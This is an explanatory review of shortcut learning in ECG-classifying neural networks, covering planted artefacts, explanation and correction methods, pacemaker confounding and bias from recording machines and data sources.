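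The plateau probably stood out here because it affected many recordings but involved few features. The network needs many features to describe heartbeats but only a handful to detect a flat line. The paper is inconsistent about how clear the result was. The appendix reports a set of outlier features, while the main text gives the ECG plateau as an example of an artefact that may not clearly show up as outliers.

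### Finding typical strategies

Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) do not look for outliers at all. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, designed the method to summarise the usual ways in which a network reaches a given answer. It models the rows of the table as a mixture of several bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(r) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

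Each cloud represents one strategy. Its centre $\mu_i$, the prototype, gives the typical relevance of each feature, $\Sigma_i$ describes the spread around the centre, and $\lambda_i$ is the cloud's weight in the mixture. The user chooses the number of clouds, and the method assigns each recording to its most likely cloud.

On the ECGs, one prototype had high relevance for features 125 and 180, and its example recordings showed the plateau. It covered 50% of the test recordings with hypertrophy, and the team had inserted the plateau into the same share. The match suggests that the network switched to using the plateau whenever it was present, although the paper doesn't report how many of the recordings the prototype covered had the plateau.

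PCX was therefore the most useful of the three methods for finding a common shortcut. It has also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted, such as a network's partial reliance on tennis balls to recognise certain dogs. But it can miss a shortcut that is mixed into several strategies. In a network for detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a feature that appeared to respond to pacemakers was relevant in all the prototypes, but no single prototype clearly represented pacemakers.

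None of these methods can distinguish a shortcut from a rare but valid sign of disease, so a person must examine examples at the end of each search. That was much easier for Pahde and colleagues because they knew what they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that the explanation methods they tested did not work well when the user did not know which artefact to expect.

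### From a few examples to a concept direction

Once somebody has found a few recordings with an artefact, the next step is to compute its concept direction $h$ from the network's activations. The bias score of a recording $x$ is then the projection of its activations $a(x)$ onto that direction:

$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

There are two main ways to compute $h$. One is to use the weights of a linear classifier, as Wagner and colleagues did for their concept test. This is good for detecting the artefact, but the weights can also reflect unrelated variation that the classifier needs to cancel out. The other is to divide the covariance between the activations and the artefact label by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this is just the difference between two averages:

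$$h = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier for finding affected recordings and the difference of averages for correcting the network.

To find more affected recordings, researchers rank the data by bias score, check the highest-scoring examples by eye, correct the labels and compute the direction again. The paper tests this ranking on images only. How well it worked depended heavily on which layer of the network was used. In one chest X-ray network, the score's AUC for separating images with a pacemaker from those without was 0.70 at an early layer and 0.98 at a later one. Some of the highest-scoring images labelled as having no pacemaker did have one.

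A high bias score shows only that the network encodes the artefact, not that it relies on it.

### Subtracting the direction

The simplest correction, called P-ClArC, needs no retraining. Whenever the network processes a recording, the method subtracts some of the concept direction from the activations and passes the result to the remaining layers:

$$a'(x) = a(x) - \lambda(x)\,h$$

It can choose the amount $\lambda(x)$ so that the new bias score equals $\bar s$, the average score of clean recordings. Multiplying both sides by $h^\top$ and solving gives

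$$\lambda(x) = \frac{h^\top a(x) - \bar s}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

Every recording then has the same bias score, so the later layers can no longer use differences along that direction. A reactive version, rP-ClArC, makes the change only under certain conditions, such as when the bias score indicates the artefact is present.

The other two methods retrain the network with an extra penalty. "Right for the Right Reasons" (RRR) penalises the network if small changes to the marked part of the input, here the first second, would alter its output. RR-ClArC does the same for small changes along the concept direction.

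Pahde and colleagues compared all four with a network they had trained further without any penalty. They also measured how much of the relevance fell on the first second, and ran a concept test. This test finds the share of recordings with a plateau whose hypertrophy score would rise after a small push along the concept direction. A share of 0.5 means the push has no consistent effect, so the table gives the distance from 0.5.

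| Method | False positive rate, attacked | Accuracy, attacked | Relevance in first second | Concept test, distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43% | 0.94 | 48% | 0.06 |
| RRR | 32% | 0.95 | 57% | 0.06 |
| RR-ClArC | 9% | 0.96 | 26% | 0.09 |
| P-ClArC and rP-ClArC | 2% | 0.96 | 28% | 0.10 |

Subtracting the direction almost eliminated the false positives, and RR-ClArC came close. RRR helped much less.

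The heat maps showed the shortcut. The uncorrected network put 48% of the relevance on the first second, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread if the network reads all ten seconds. Relevance was less dependable for measuring how well the shortcut had been corrected. RRR lowered the false positive rate by a quarter but raised the first second's share of the relevance to 57%.

The concept test did worse. Its result for the uncorrected network was close to 0.5, meaning no effect, even though the plateau misled that network in 43% of recordings without hypertrophy. The result moved slightly further from 0.5 as the false positives disappeared. One possible reason is saturation, since the plateau may already have pushed the network's score near its maximum. Someone who ran only the concept test would probably have concluded that the network ignored the plateau.

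### Did the correction harm the diagnosis?

With every correction method, accuracy on clean ECGs stayed at 0.96 and the false positive rate stayed at 0.00. But both figures could be the same even if a correction had made the network stop diagnosing hypertrophy altogether. The network would then miss every case, about 10% of recordings, but on only one of 23 labels, so accuracy would fall by at most 0.004, which rounding to two decimals could hide. The false positive rate would be zero on both test sets.

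The paper doesn't report the corrected network's sensitivity on ECGs. Without it, these results can't show whether the correction repaired the network or stopped it from recognising the disease.

In the image tests, applying P-ClArC to every image cut accuracy on clean images from 0.85 to 0.42 in one skin-lesion network, and from 0.97 to 0.78 in a network that looked for disease in the digestive tract. The authors call this collateral damage, meaning that the direction for the artefact overlaps with directions that the network needs for the diagnosis. The reactive version, which leaves clean images alone, avoided most of the loss, with accuracies of 0.84 and 0.97. For ECGs, the two versions gave identical figures.

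Overlap is especially likely when researchers learn the direction from the biased data. Every training ECG with a plateau also had hypertrophy, so the difference between the average of these recordings and the average of ordinary ones would include some of the disease as well as the plateau. Subtracting it would remove both. Researchers can avoid this with a planted signal by adding it to healthy recordings. For a natural artefact, they would need to find healthy patients whose recordings contain it, and there may be few in a badly biased dataset.

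### Natural shortcuts are harder to find

The plateau is unusually easy to detect. Lead II always equals lead I plus lead III, so a loose electrode or an interfering machine that disturbed lead II would also disturb at least one of the other two. The plateau changed lead II alone. It also appeared in the same place every time and never in a control recording. Interference from an operating theatre, by contrast, can run through the whole recording and overlap the ST segment.

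PTB-XL also contains natural artefacts. Its curators removed spikes caused by switching the machines on or off, and a technical expert marked recordings with hum, baseline drift or electrode problems. Pahde and colleagues looked for natural shortcuts in their image datasets, but on ECGs they tested only the planted plateau. Their results therefore show that the searches can find a strong, localised shortcut in an ECG network, but not how often they would find a weaker or more diffuse one or raise a false alarm.

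The plateau experiment leaves out shortcuts that vary by degree, such as one described in *Reveal to Revise*. Radiologists mark X-rays of the left hand with a metal letter L. In a dataset of children's hands, all the images had been scaled so that the hands were about the same size, which made the letter larger on the X-rays of younger children. A network trained to estimate bone age could use the letter's size. Inspecting individual features revealed this, but SpRAy showed no corresponding cluster, because differences in the letter's size did not neatly divide the images into those with the shortcut and those without it. For the same reason, an attacked test set that only added or removed the letter would be a poor test.

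Planting a signal also does not guarantee that a network will use it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) built five false correlations into sound recordings, and the networks learned only four of them as shortcuts. The paper's search method clearly identified three of the four, but reported the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for networks without a shortcut. A fair test of a detector therefore first needs a test set attacked with the planted signal, to establish which networks learned a shortcut.

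In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) ran a harder test on PTB-XL. They planted three artefacts, one per network, in 98% of the recordings labelled as heart attacks and 2% of the others. One was a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, similar to the plateau. The other two, mains hum and a filter that removes detail above about 20 Hz, affect the whole recording. The filter only removes detail, so it adds nothing that a heat map could highlight.

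The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, instead of clustering relevance scores. The model could read and edit each network's weights and run the network on recordings or on signals of its own design. It correctly named all three artefacts and reported none in a control case, where the network did worse only because the patients were more seriously ill. Before the model edited the weights, the artefacts flipped 75% to 91% of the heart attack predictions. Afterwards, they flipped 0% to 2%, and the AUC for heart attacks rose from between 0.67 and 0.69 to between 0.84 and 0.86. This AUC is much better evidence of a successful repair than accuracy averaged over 23 labels, because it covers one diagnosis and takes missed cases into account.

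Varam and colleagues gave the model some help by telling it that the network performed worse at a second hospital, especially on heart attacks, and that any reliance on something other than the heart was a defect. A hospital checking a network before first use would have no second set of results showing that something was wrong. The researchers also ran each case only once and kept only networks in which the shortcut did clear damage.

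## Pacemakers and pacing spikes

A pacemaker adds an artificial signal to the ECG, much like the plateau that Pahde and colleagues inserted, but the pacemaker's signal occurs in unaltered recordings, usually from patients with heart disease. A network could use it to predict heart failure, atrial fibrillation or old age. Three research groups have measured how networks perform with and without pacemaker patients. Their results differ, and none of the groups altered the pacing itself to test the networks.

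### What a pacemaker does to the ECG

A pacemaker is a battery-powered device, usually placed below the collarbone, with one or more wires running through a vein into the heart. Doctors mostly implant one when the heart's natural pacemaker fires too slowly, or when signals from the atria fail to reach the ventricles (atrioventricular block). If the device senses no heartbeat within a set time, it sends a brief electrical pulse down a wire, and the heart muscle at the wire's tip contracts.

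On the ECG, the pulse appears as a thin vertical line called a pacing spike. A pulse in the atrium produces a spike and then a P wave, often followed by a normal QRS complex. A pulse in the right ventricle produces a spike and then a wide QRS complex, because the activation spreads slowly from muscle cell to muscle cell instead of along the heart's fast conducting fibres. The ventricles also recover in an unusual order, which shifts the ST segment and the T wave. Graf, Hempel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence of Pacemaker Artifacts on Deep Neural Networks for ECG Classification* that ECG software can mistake paced beats for left bundle branch block or a heart attack.

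Many pacemakers fire only when needed, so a patient with one may have an ECG with no pacing spikes. A hospital's records usually show who has a pacemaker but not whether it fired during a given recording.

### Whether the spike survives recording

A modern pacemaker's pulse often lasts a quarter of a millisecond or less. A machine that simply read the voltage 500 times a second, or once every 2 milliseconds, would miss seven out of eight quarter-millisecond pulses. Technical standards therefore call for machines to sample the incoming signal at least 10,000 times a second. The machine can then detect the pulses before it reduces the data to 500 or 1,000 samples a second for storage.

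Filtering the signal before reducing it makes the pulse lower and wider. For an idealised filter that passes everything below a cut-off frequency $f_c$ and nothing above it, a pulse of height $A$ and duration $d$ comes out with a peak of about

$$A_{\text{out}} \approx 2 f_c\, d\, A$$

With a cut-off of 150 Hz, a 0.25-millisecond pulse keeps 7.5% of its original height, so a 2-millivolt pulse becomes a bump of 0.15 millivolts. With a cut-off of 40 Hz, it shrinks to 0.04 millivolts, which is easy to overlook next to a QRS complex. But the pulse also widens, which makes it easier for a network to detect. Spikes in stored 500 Hz recordings can last about 18 milliseconds, or nine samples, which is long enough for a convolutional filter to detect.

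Real filters differ from this idealised one, and some machines enlarge the pulses they detect so that doctors can see them. The same pacemaker may therefore produce a tall spike in one hospital's recordings and almost none in another's. A network that relied on the spike could fail when moved between these hospitals, even if the patients were identical.

Without the pacing spike, a network might still recognise pacing from the wide QRS complex, but the spike seems to add some information. In an experiment on detecting paced rhythm, filtering the recordings to between 0.5 and 40 Hz lowered the network's sensitivity, probably because it weakened the spikes.

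### Why pacing predicts disease

Graf and colleagues cite research in which at least 5% of patients develop atrial fibrillation each year after receiving a pacemaker, with a lifetime risk of 30% to 50%. They attribute this mainly to the patients' age and other heart disease. Heart failure is also common in people with pacemakers. Doctors treat some heart failure with pacemakers that stimulate both ventricles, and years of pacing the right ventricle alone can weaken the heart.

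Pacing is a confounder in most hospital datasets, and networks trained to detect paced rhythm reach AUCs of about 0.99. The recording therefore contains information about pacing, but a network trained to find heart failure does not necessarily use it.

A network can sometimes be right to treat pacing spikes as evidence of heart disease, as a cardiologist would. But a network that finds disease by recognising people whom doctors have already treated is of little use for finding undiagnosed patients. It also can't use pacing to tell one paced patient from another.

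### Atrial fibrillation in patients with pacemakers

In atrial fibrillation the P waves disappear and the heartbeat becomes irregular. A pacemaker that drives the ventricles at a steady rate can hide the irregularity while the atria continue to fibrillate.

Graf and colleagues tested a network that another team had trained on 2,322,513 Brazilian ECGs to detect six conditions, including atrial fibrillation. The test recordings came from MIMIC-IV, a large American hospital database. The researchers used diagnosis codes to form four groups of 541 recordings, one for each combination of atrial fibrillation and pacemaker status. They matched each recording with fibrillation to a control with the same sex and pacemaker status and an age within one year. They excluded patients with implanted defibrillators and any recording made before a patient's first pacemaker code.

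The table gives their results at the network's standard threshold. The numbers of flagged controls follow from the specificities.

| | No pacemaker | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Sensitivity | 0.630 | 0.423 |
| Specificity | 0.950 | 0.957 |
| Fibrillation recordings flagged, of 541 | 341 | 229 |
| Controls flagged, of 541 | 27 | 23 |

The network clearly performed worse in patients with pacemakers. Graf and colleagues do not discuss whether it used pacing as a shortcut, but their figures make it unlikely that the network learned that pacing means atrial fibrillation. If it had, it should have flagged many of the controls with pacemakers, but it flagged slightly fewer of them than of the other controls.

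The results fit better with a shortcut in the opposite direction, in which the network treats pacing as evidence against atrial fibrillation. It would then miss more cases, while specificity would rise slightly or stay the same. A network could learn this if the doctors who labelled its training data rarely reported fibrillation underneath a paced rhythm. Specificity was already 0.95 without a pacemaker, so it had little room to rise, and a difference of four controls could easily be due to chance.

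If the network lowered the score of every recording in the pacemaker groups by the same amount, sensitivity would fall at the fixed threshold, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the scores would not change. The AUC fell by 0.08, so a uniform penalty can't be the whole explanation. A penalty that applied only to recordings with active pacing could lower the AUC if a larger share of the patients with fibrillation than of the controls were being paced at the time, but diagnosis codes can't show whether this was so.

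The simplest explanation is that pacing hides signs of fibrillation, which accounts for all the figures without any shortcut. Graf and colleagues also suggest that the network was trained on few paced ECGs, because pacemakers are less common in Brazil. The labels may have contributed too, since a patient coded with chronic atrial fibrillation was not necessarily in fibrillation during the ten-second recording. The network missed 37% of the cases even in patients without a pacemaker.

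### Relevance scores with no place for the spike

Graf and colleagues applied integrated gradients, following Bender and colleagues, to find out what influenced the network. They averaged the relevance over each group because the effects in a single recording are weak, and did this separately for the P wave, the QRS complex, the ST segment and the T wave. Lead V1 had the highest relevance both with and without a pacemaker. This is plausible for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, since cardiologists also use V1 to look for atrial disorders.

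The team then compared the cases the network detected with those it missed. In V1, total relevance was 52.7% lower in missed cases without a pacemaker and 70.6% lower in those with one. Some of this drop follows from the method, because total relevance depends on the network's score, and missed cases have lower scores by definition.

In the pacemaker group, relevance fell least in the P-wave segment, by 31.1%, compared with 84.5% in the ST segment. Negative relevance there also increased. Graf and colleagues conclude that the P-wave segment was particularly important when the network wrongly ruled out fibrillation, perhaps because pacing changes atrial activity.

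The pacing spike is another possible explanation, but they did not test it, and their analysis had no separate category for spikes. An atrial spike comes just before the P wave and a ventricular spike just before the QRS complex, so relevance on a spike could count towards either segment or fall between them. A patient in atrial fibrillation has no true P wave, so the "P-wave segment" in these recordings is a stretch of signal before the QRS complex, where a ventricular spike would be. The negative relevance there could come from the spike, from small atrial waves or from their absence.

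Plotting the relevance at each sample around the spikes would be a better check, but its reliability depends on the attribution method. In the wave-height tests by Wagner and colleagues, integrated gradients favoured the QRS complex whichever wave mattered. A ventricular spike is at the very edge of the QRS complex, so such a map could easily fail to distinguish the two.

For a network trained on PTB-XL to recognise active pacemakers, heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the pacing spikes just before each QRS complex. The spikes are a legitimate sign in this task because the network is meant to detect pacing.

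### Retraining on paced recordings

*Finetuning enables Atrial Fibrillation Detection in 12-Lead Electrocardiograms with Active Pacing* describes an attempt to repair this kind of failure by further training an existing network on recordings from the Harvard-Emory ECG Database. The researchers again used four matched groups, but defined them by active pacing instead of by whether the patient had a pacemaker. Half of the paced recordings and half of the unpaced ones showed fibrillation, so pacing alone could not predict the label.

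On paced recordings from MIMIC-IV, the retrained network's accuracy was 22.8% higher and its F1 score 15.9% higher than those of the state-of-the-art network used for comparison. Paced ECGs must therefore still contain enough evidence of fibrillation for a network to do considerably better. The improvement doesn't show what was wrong before, since retraining on balanced groups would help whether a network had seen too few paced ECGs or had learned to treat pacing as evidence against fibrillation.

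Three cardiologists reviewed 200 of the paced recordings without knowing the diagnoses. Their majority vote had a sensitivity of 57.9% and a specificity of 98.0%, a pattern similar to that of the network in Graf's study. This supports the idea that pacing hides fibrillation from anyone who relies on the usual signs. The retrained network had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 78.6%, so it found many more cases but also raised about ten times as many false alarms among the controls.

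Matching patients on pacing still leaves the type of pacemaker as a possible shortcut. Pacing the atria is pointless in permanent atrial fibrillation, so doctors usually implant a device that paces only the ventricles. Patients whose atria still beat normally more often receive a dual-chamber device, which can also pace the atria. Even among paced patients, an atrial spike is evidence against permanent fibrillation. A network could use that spike to exceed the cardiologists' sensitivity without detecting any more fibrillation from the heart's own electrical activity. Measuring its performance separately for each type of pacemaker would test this.

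### A network that flagged every paced patient

Pacing produced the opposite error in a network for detecting structural heart disease. *Impact of arrhythmias on the performance of a deep learning model* (Fujiki, 2025), a conference abstract from the University of Tokyo Hospital, describes a network that uses an ECG to predict twelve cardiac ultrasound findings related to heart failure. The team combined its outputs to predict whether a patient had at least one of these findings. They had 229,439 pairs of ECGs and scans from eight centres, and tested the combined prediction on 29,411 pairs from a centre they had not used for training.

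The AUC was 0.78 in patients without an arrhythmia, 0.68 in those with atrial fibrillation and 0.62 in those with a paced rhythm. It was 0.80 in patients whose only listed abnormality was premature ventricular beats, which are extra beats that start in the ventricles. The network classified every patient with a paced rhythm or atrial fibrillation as abnormal, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero in both groups.

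Pacing, or something that accompanies it, may have pushed all the scores above the chosen threshold. This explanation is more likely than a rule of "paced, therefore abnormal", which would produce the same result at that threshold but would give every paced patient the same score, and so an AUC of 0.5 in this group. The actual AUC of 0.62 suggests that the network still ranked paced patients by something else, though not very well.

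Pacing spikes can't explain the identical result in atrial fibrillation, which doesn't produce them. Patients with pacemakers and patients with atrial fibrillation both tend to be older and to have more heart disease. Paced patients also have a wide QRS complex, which can indicate a diseased ventricle. A network could therefore give both groups high scores without detecting spikes.

High scores may even be justified. If nine in ten paced patients had at least one of the twelve findings, it would be reasonable for a network with no other information about them to flag them all. The abstract doesn't give the number of paced patients or the share with a normal scan. If only ten had a normal scan, a network with a true specificity of about 25% could still flag all ten. Fujiki suggests that altered signals or too little training data caused the failure and calls for further work to find out which.

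### Better results with pacemakers included

Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, report a more suggestive sign of a shortcut, although they interpret it as reassuring. They trained a network on ECGs from hospitals in Alberta, Canada, to predict fifteen heart and circulatory diagnoses, and tested it on 97,631 other patients. They then repeated the test without the 1.5% of patients who had a pacemaker, an implanted defibrillator or a mechanical pump supporting the heart, which left 96,164.

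When the researchers removed patients with devices, the average AUC over the fifteen diagnoses barely changed. But the AUC fell from 0.844 to about 0.812 for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, and from 0.901 to about 0.885 for atrioventricular block. The researchers conclude that the network is robust, and note that it performed even better with pacemaker ECGs included.

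A shortcut would produce better performance here. Doctors implant defibrillators in many patients who have had ventricular tachycardia and pacemakers in many who have atrioventricular block, so a device is strong evidence for either label. The labels came from the diagnosis codes for the whole hospital stay, so an ECG could be labeled as ventricular tachycardia even if the heart was beating normally during the recording. This makes indirect clues more useful to a network.

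Some arithmetic shows how much the device patients must have contributed. If a share $f$ of the cases have a device, and removing the few controls with devices makes little difference, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} \approx f\,\text{AUC}_{\text{device}} + (1-f)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no device}}$$

where $\text{AUC}_{\text{device}}$ compares the cases with devices to the controls. It cannot exceed 1, so for ventricular tachycardia

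$$f \gtrsim \frac{0.844-0.812}{1-0.812} \approx 0.17$$

At least roughly one in six ventricular tachycardia cases must therefore have come from patients with devices, and those cases must have scored well above most controls. The same calculation gives about one in seven for atrioventricular block.

This is good evidence of a confounder, but it does not prove that the network relied on pacing. Patients with devices might have had more severe disease, with signs that are easier to detect. Kalmady and colleagues compared the whole test set with the part that had no devices, and did not report the AUC within the device group. If the network mainly recognised pacing, it would be poor at distinguishing device patients with ventricular tachycardia from those without it. This would barely affect the overall AUC because the device group is so small.

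Their heat maps do not show whether the network uses pacing either. Grad-CAM highlighted P waves for atrioventricular block and abnormal beats for ventricular tachycardia, but each map shows one recording that the researchers chose as representative, and the network could use pacing in other patients.

### Testing the spike directly

No one seems to have published an experiment that removes the pacing spikes from a diagnostic network's test recordings and checks whether the network's predictions change, although software for removing spikes exists. One open-source program finds each spike by its steep slope and replaces it with a flat line at the voltage just before the spike. In a test on 22 recordings, it correctly marked 74.5% of the samples that belonged to spikes and wrongly marked 0.4% of the others. Without manual correction, about a quarter of the spike samples would remain, which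 may be enough for a network to use.

Removing the spikes would leave the wide QRS complexes in place. If the predictions stayed the same, the network might not be using pacing, or it might be detecting it from the QRS complexes. Adding spikes to unpaced test recordings would isolate the effect of the spike, provided the added spikes had the height and width that the hospital's own machines produce.

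Some patients already provide a similar comparison. Those who need pacing only in the atrium can have spikes with a normal QRS complex, while those with left bundle branch block and no pacemaker have a wide QRS complex without spikes. If a heart-failure network gave patients with atrial pacing unusually high scores compared with similar patients without it, the spike would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would have to match the patients for age and heart scan results, because people who need atrial pacing differ from those who do not.

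## The recording machine and the source database

Every ECG machine slightly alters the signal it records. This does little harm if the same machines record both cases and controls, but if the two groups come from different hospitals or databases, a network can learn to recognise the source and predict the diagnosis from it.

### How a machine marks a recording

A machine's filters change the shape of the waves. A filter that removes everything above 25 Hz leaves the tip of the R wave rounder than one that keeps frequencies up to 100 Hz. The sampling rate sets another limit, because a digital signal can contain only frequencies below half that rate. A recording sampled 128 times a second has nothing above 64 Hz, and converting it to a higher rate later does not restore the missing detail.

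Machines also round each voltage to the nearest step. A 12-bit machine has 4,096 steps, so if it covers −10 to +10 millivolts, each step is 4.9 microvolts. Where the ECG is nearly flat, the recorded voltage jumps between neighbouring steps, and the size of the jumps can reveal which machine made the recording. The mains supply alternates at 50 Hz in Europe and China and at 60 Hz in the United States, so faint interference at the mains frequency, or the gap left by a notch filter that removes it, can distinguish an American recording from a European one.

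Researchers can add a clue to a recording's source when they prepare the data. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, combined ECGs lasting 5 to 144 seconds. They cropped the longer ones and padded the shorter ones with zeros so that each had 4,096 samples at 250 samples per second, or about 16 seconds. A ten-second ECG padded this way is 39% zeros, and a six-second one is 63% zeros. The network can therefore detect a short recording's original length, and typical lengths differed between sources.

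Most of these traces are tiny at any one sample but run through the whole recording, so a network can average them over thousands of samples. A heat map shows them poorly because no part of the recording stands out.

### When the machine predicts the diagnosis

Suppose machine A recorded 80% of the cases and 20% of the controls, and machine B recorded the rest. A network that identifies only the machine, and flags every recording from A as a case, would have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.80. If each machine had recorded half the cases and half the controls, the same network would have a sensitivity and specificity of 50%, which is no better than guessing. It would flag every patient at a hospital that owns only machine A and no patients at a hospital that owns only machine B.

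A real network can combine the machine with signs of disease. If the machine tells us nothing about how clear those signs are, the best way to combine them is to multiply the odds of disease:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times \frac{P(\text{signs}\mid\text{case})}{P(\text{signs}\mid\text{control})}\times\frac{P(\text{machine}\mid\text{case})}{P(\text{machine}\mid\text{control})}$$

The last factor is 4 for machine A and ¼ for machine B, so the odds of disease can differ sixteenfold between two identical hearts recorded on different machines. The effect of this difference depends on how strong the genuine signs are. The table gives the AUC for a weak sign and a strong one, assuming that the logarithm of the evidence from the heart follows a bell curve of the same width in cases and controls.

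| | Weak sign | Strong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Heart signs alone | 0.60 | 0.990 |
| Heart signs and machine, 80/20 data | 0.83 | 0.994 |
| The same network, machines balanced | 0.55 | 0.984 |

The machine hardly changes the results with the strong sign, but with the weak sign it makes a nearly useless test look good. Once the machines are balanced, the network trained on the weak sign does worse than if it had never learned about them, because the machine now only adds noise to its score.

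### Pooling Danish and British cohorts

Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff (2026) found the same dependence on difficulty in real recordings. They pooled 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained a convolutional network to identify each ECG's cohort. In five-fold cross-validation, its accuracy was 93.4% and its F1 score was 77.1%. The F1 score is less sensitive to differences in cohort size, so the gap suggests that the network recognised some of the smaller cohorts much less reliably.

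Then they tested whether this information biases predictions. They compared an outcome that is easy to predict from an ECG, the patient's sex, with a difficult one, diabetes, and varied whether the outcome was equally common in every cohort. They found bias only when the outcome was both difficult to predict and unevenly distributed across cohorts. Because the bias depended on the distribution, it is evidence that the network relied on the cohort, which the recognition test alone could not show.

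The team could not explain how the network recognised the cohorts. The type of ECG machine, the software, and the patients' sex, age and other illnesses did not account for it. Differences in practice between study centres, such as where staff place the electrodes, might explain it. Matching cases and controls on the make of the machine may not be enough, since the network may be using a difference that nobody has recorded.

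Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend that anyone who pools cohorts first train a baseline model to tell the cohorts apart, and use it to judge how strong the confounding is. In the 80/20 example, a baseline that used only the identity of the machine would have an AUC of 0.80. A diagnostic network with an AUC of 0.83 would improve on that by only 0.03.

### Telling five sources apart

Leinonen and colleagues ran a similar test on public data that many ECG researchers use. They combined 103,438 recordings from five sources: three in China, one in the United States, and one mostly in Germany. They trained a network on 70% of the recordings to identify each recording's source and tested it on the rest.

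Always guessing the largest source would have given an accuracy of 42.4%. A network given only the diagnoses reached 62.5%, because some conditions were much more common in some sources than in others. A network given the ECG, age and sex instead reached 96.9%, and adding the diagnoses raised this only to 97.3%. The researchers had converted all the signals to the same sampling rate and scaled them to the same range for their diagnostic networks. If they prepared the data for this test in the same way, those steps did not hide the source.

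The result doesn't show how much of the information came from the machines. The patients' average age was 50 in one Chinese source and between 58 and 63 in the others, and their hearts differed too. Most of the data also lacked patient identifiers, so recordings of one patient could have been in both the training and the test set, which would make the sources look easier to recognise than they are. Recording the same people on two machines, a few minutes apart, would be a much better test of whether the machines leave a recognisable trace.

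Because diagnoses differed between sources, the source could be a very useful shortcut. Of the 8,473 recordings with atrial flutter, a fast and regular rhythm of the atria, 8,060 came from one source, the combined collection from the Chinese cities of Shaoxing and Ningbo. A network that recognised this source and labelled all of its recordings, and no others, as flutter would have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 62%.

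Some of this imbalance probably comes from differences in labelling rather than in patients. Flutter was more than four times as common as atrial fibrillation in the Shaoxing and Ningbo collection, whereas fibrillation was ten times as common as flutter in the other four sources. Doctors can confuse the two rhythms on an ECG, so the hospitals may have labelled them differently. If so, a network trained on all five sources could improve its score by labelling the same tracing "flutter" when it detected that the tracing came from this collection and "fibrillation" otherwise. This shortcut would be useless or harmful at a new hospital.

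### Testing on a source left out of training

A shortcut based on a recording's source should fail at a hospital that was not in the training data. One way to check for such a shortcut is to train on all the sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each source has been the test set. Leinonen and colleagues compared this method with ordinary cross-validation, which pools recordings from all the sources and splits them at random.

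They set aside one of the five sources as a stand-in for a new hospital. They used both methods on the other four to estimate how well a model would do there, then checked the estimate against the source they had set aside. They repeated this for each source and for four types of model: two neural networks (a convolutional network and a transformer) and two simpler models (logistic regression and XGBoost). The simpler models used the patient's age and sex and twenty measurements from lead II. The table gives the errors in the estimated AUC, averaged over diagnoses. A positive average error means the estimate was too optimistic. The typical error is a root mean square, so positive and negative errors don't cancel out as they can in the average.

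| Model | Average error, random split | Average error, held-out source | Typical error, random split | Typical error, held-out source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random splitting overestimated the performance of every model. Holding out a source gave estimates that were about right on average, but for the convolutional network they were still typically off by 0.137, so testing a network at one outside hospital gives rather little information about how it will perform at another.

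A drop in performance at a new source doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. Logistic regression on twenty measurements from one lead also did worse at new sources than under random splitting, although those measurements contain far less information about the recording machine than the full signal does. Differences in patients and labelling must explain part of the drop, perhaps most of it.

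Good performance at a new source also doesn't prove that a model is free of shortcuts. When Leinonen and colleagues trained models on one source and tested them on another, some scored higher on recordings from Shandong Provincial Hospital than in cross-validation on their own source. About 60% of the Shandong recordings were normal, which may have made them easier to classify. A shortcut can also keep working at a new hospital, for instance if both hospitals use one make of machine in the emergency department and another in the outpatient clinic.

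Leaving a source out also gives the model less varied data to learn from, so with only two or three hospitals, the estimate can be too pessimistic. Even five sources are not many, and three of these, with over 70% of the recordings, were in one country.

### Heart failure from one database, healthy hearts from another

This problem is most extreme when all the cases come from one database and all the controls from another. *A convolutional neural network approach to detect congestive heart failure* (Porumb, Iadanza and colleagues, 2020) reported 100% accuracy for a network trained on 490,505 heartbeats. Newspapers and social media spread the claim that artificial intelligence could detect heart failure from a single heartbeat.

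The heartbeats came from two public PhysioNet collections. The *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database* contains recordings, each about 20 hours long, of 15 patients with severe heart failure. The *MIT-BIH Normal Sinus Rhythm Database* (1999) contains long recordings of 18 people with no significant rhythm disorder. Both groups came from the same Boston hospital, but the recordings differ in several ways unrelated to heart failure.

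One difference is the sampling rate. *Inter-Patient Congestive Heart Failure Detection Using ECG-Convolution-Vision Transformer Network* notes that the patients were recorded at 250 samples a second and the healthy people at 128. If researchers don't correct for this, a QRS complex lasting a tenth of a second covers 25 samples in a patient and about 13 in a healthy person. Patients' QRS complexes would then be about twice as wide in the network's input, and a wide QRS complex is also a real sign of heart disease.

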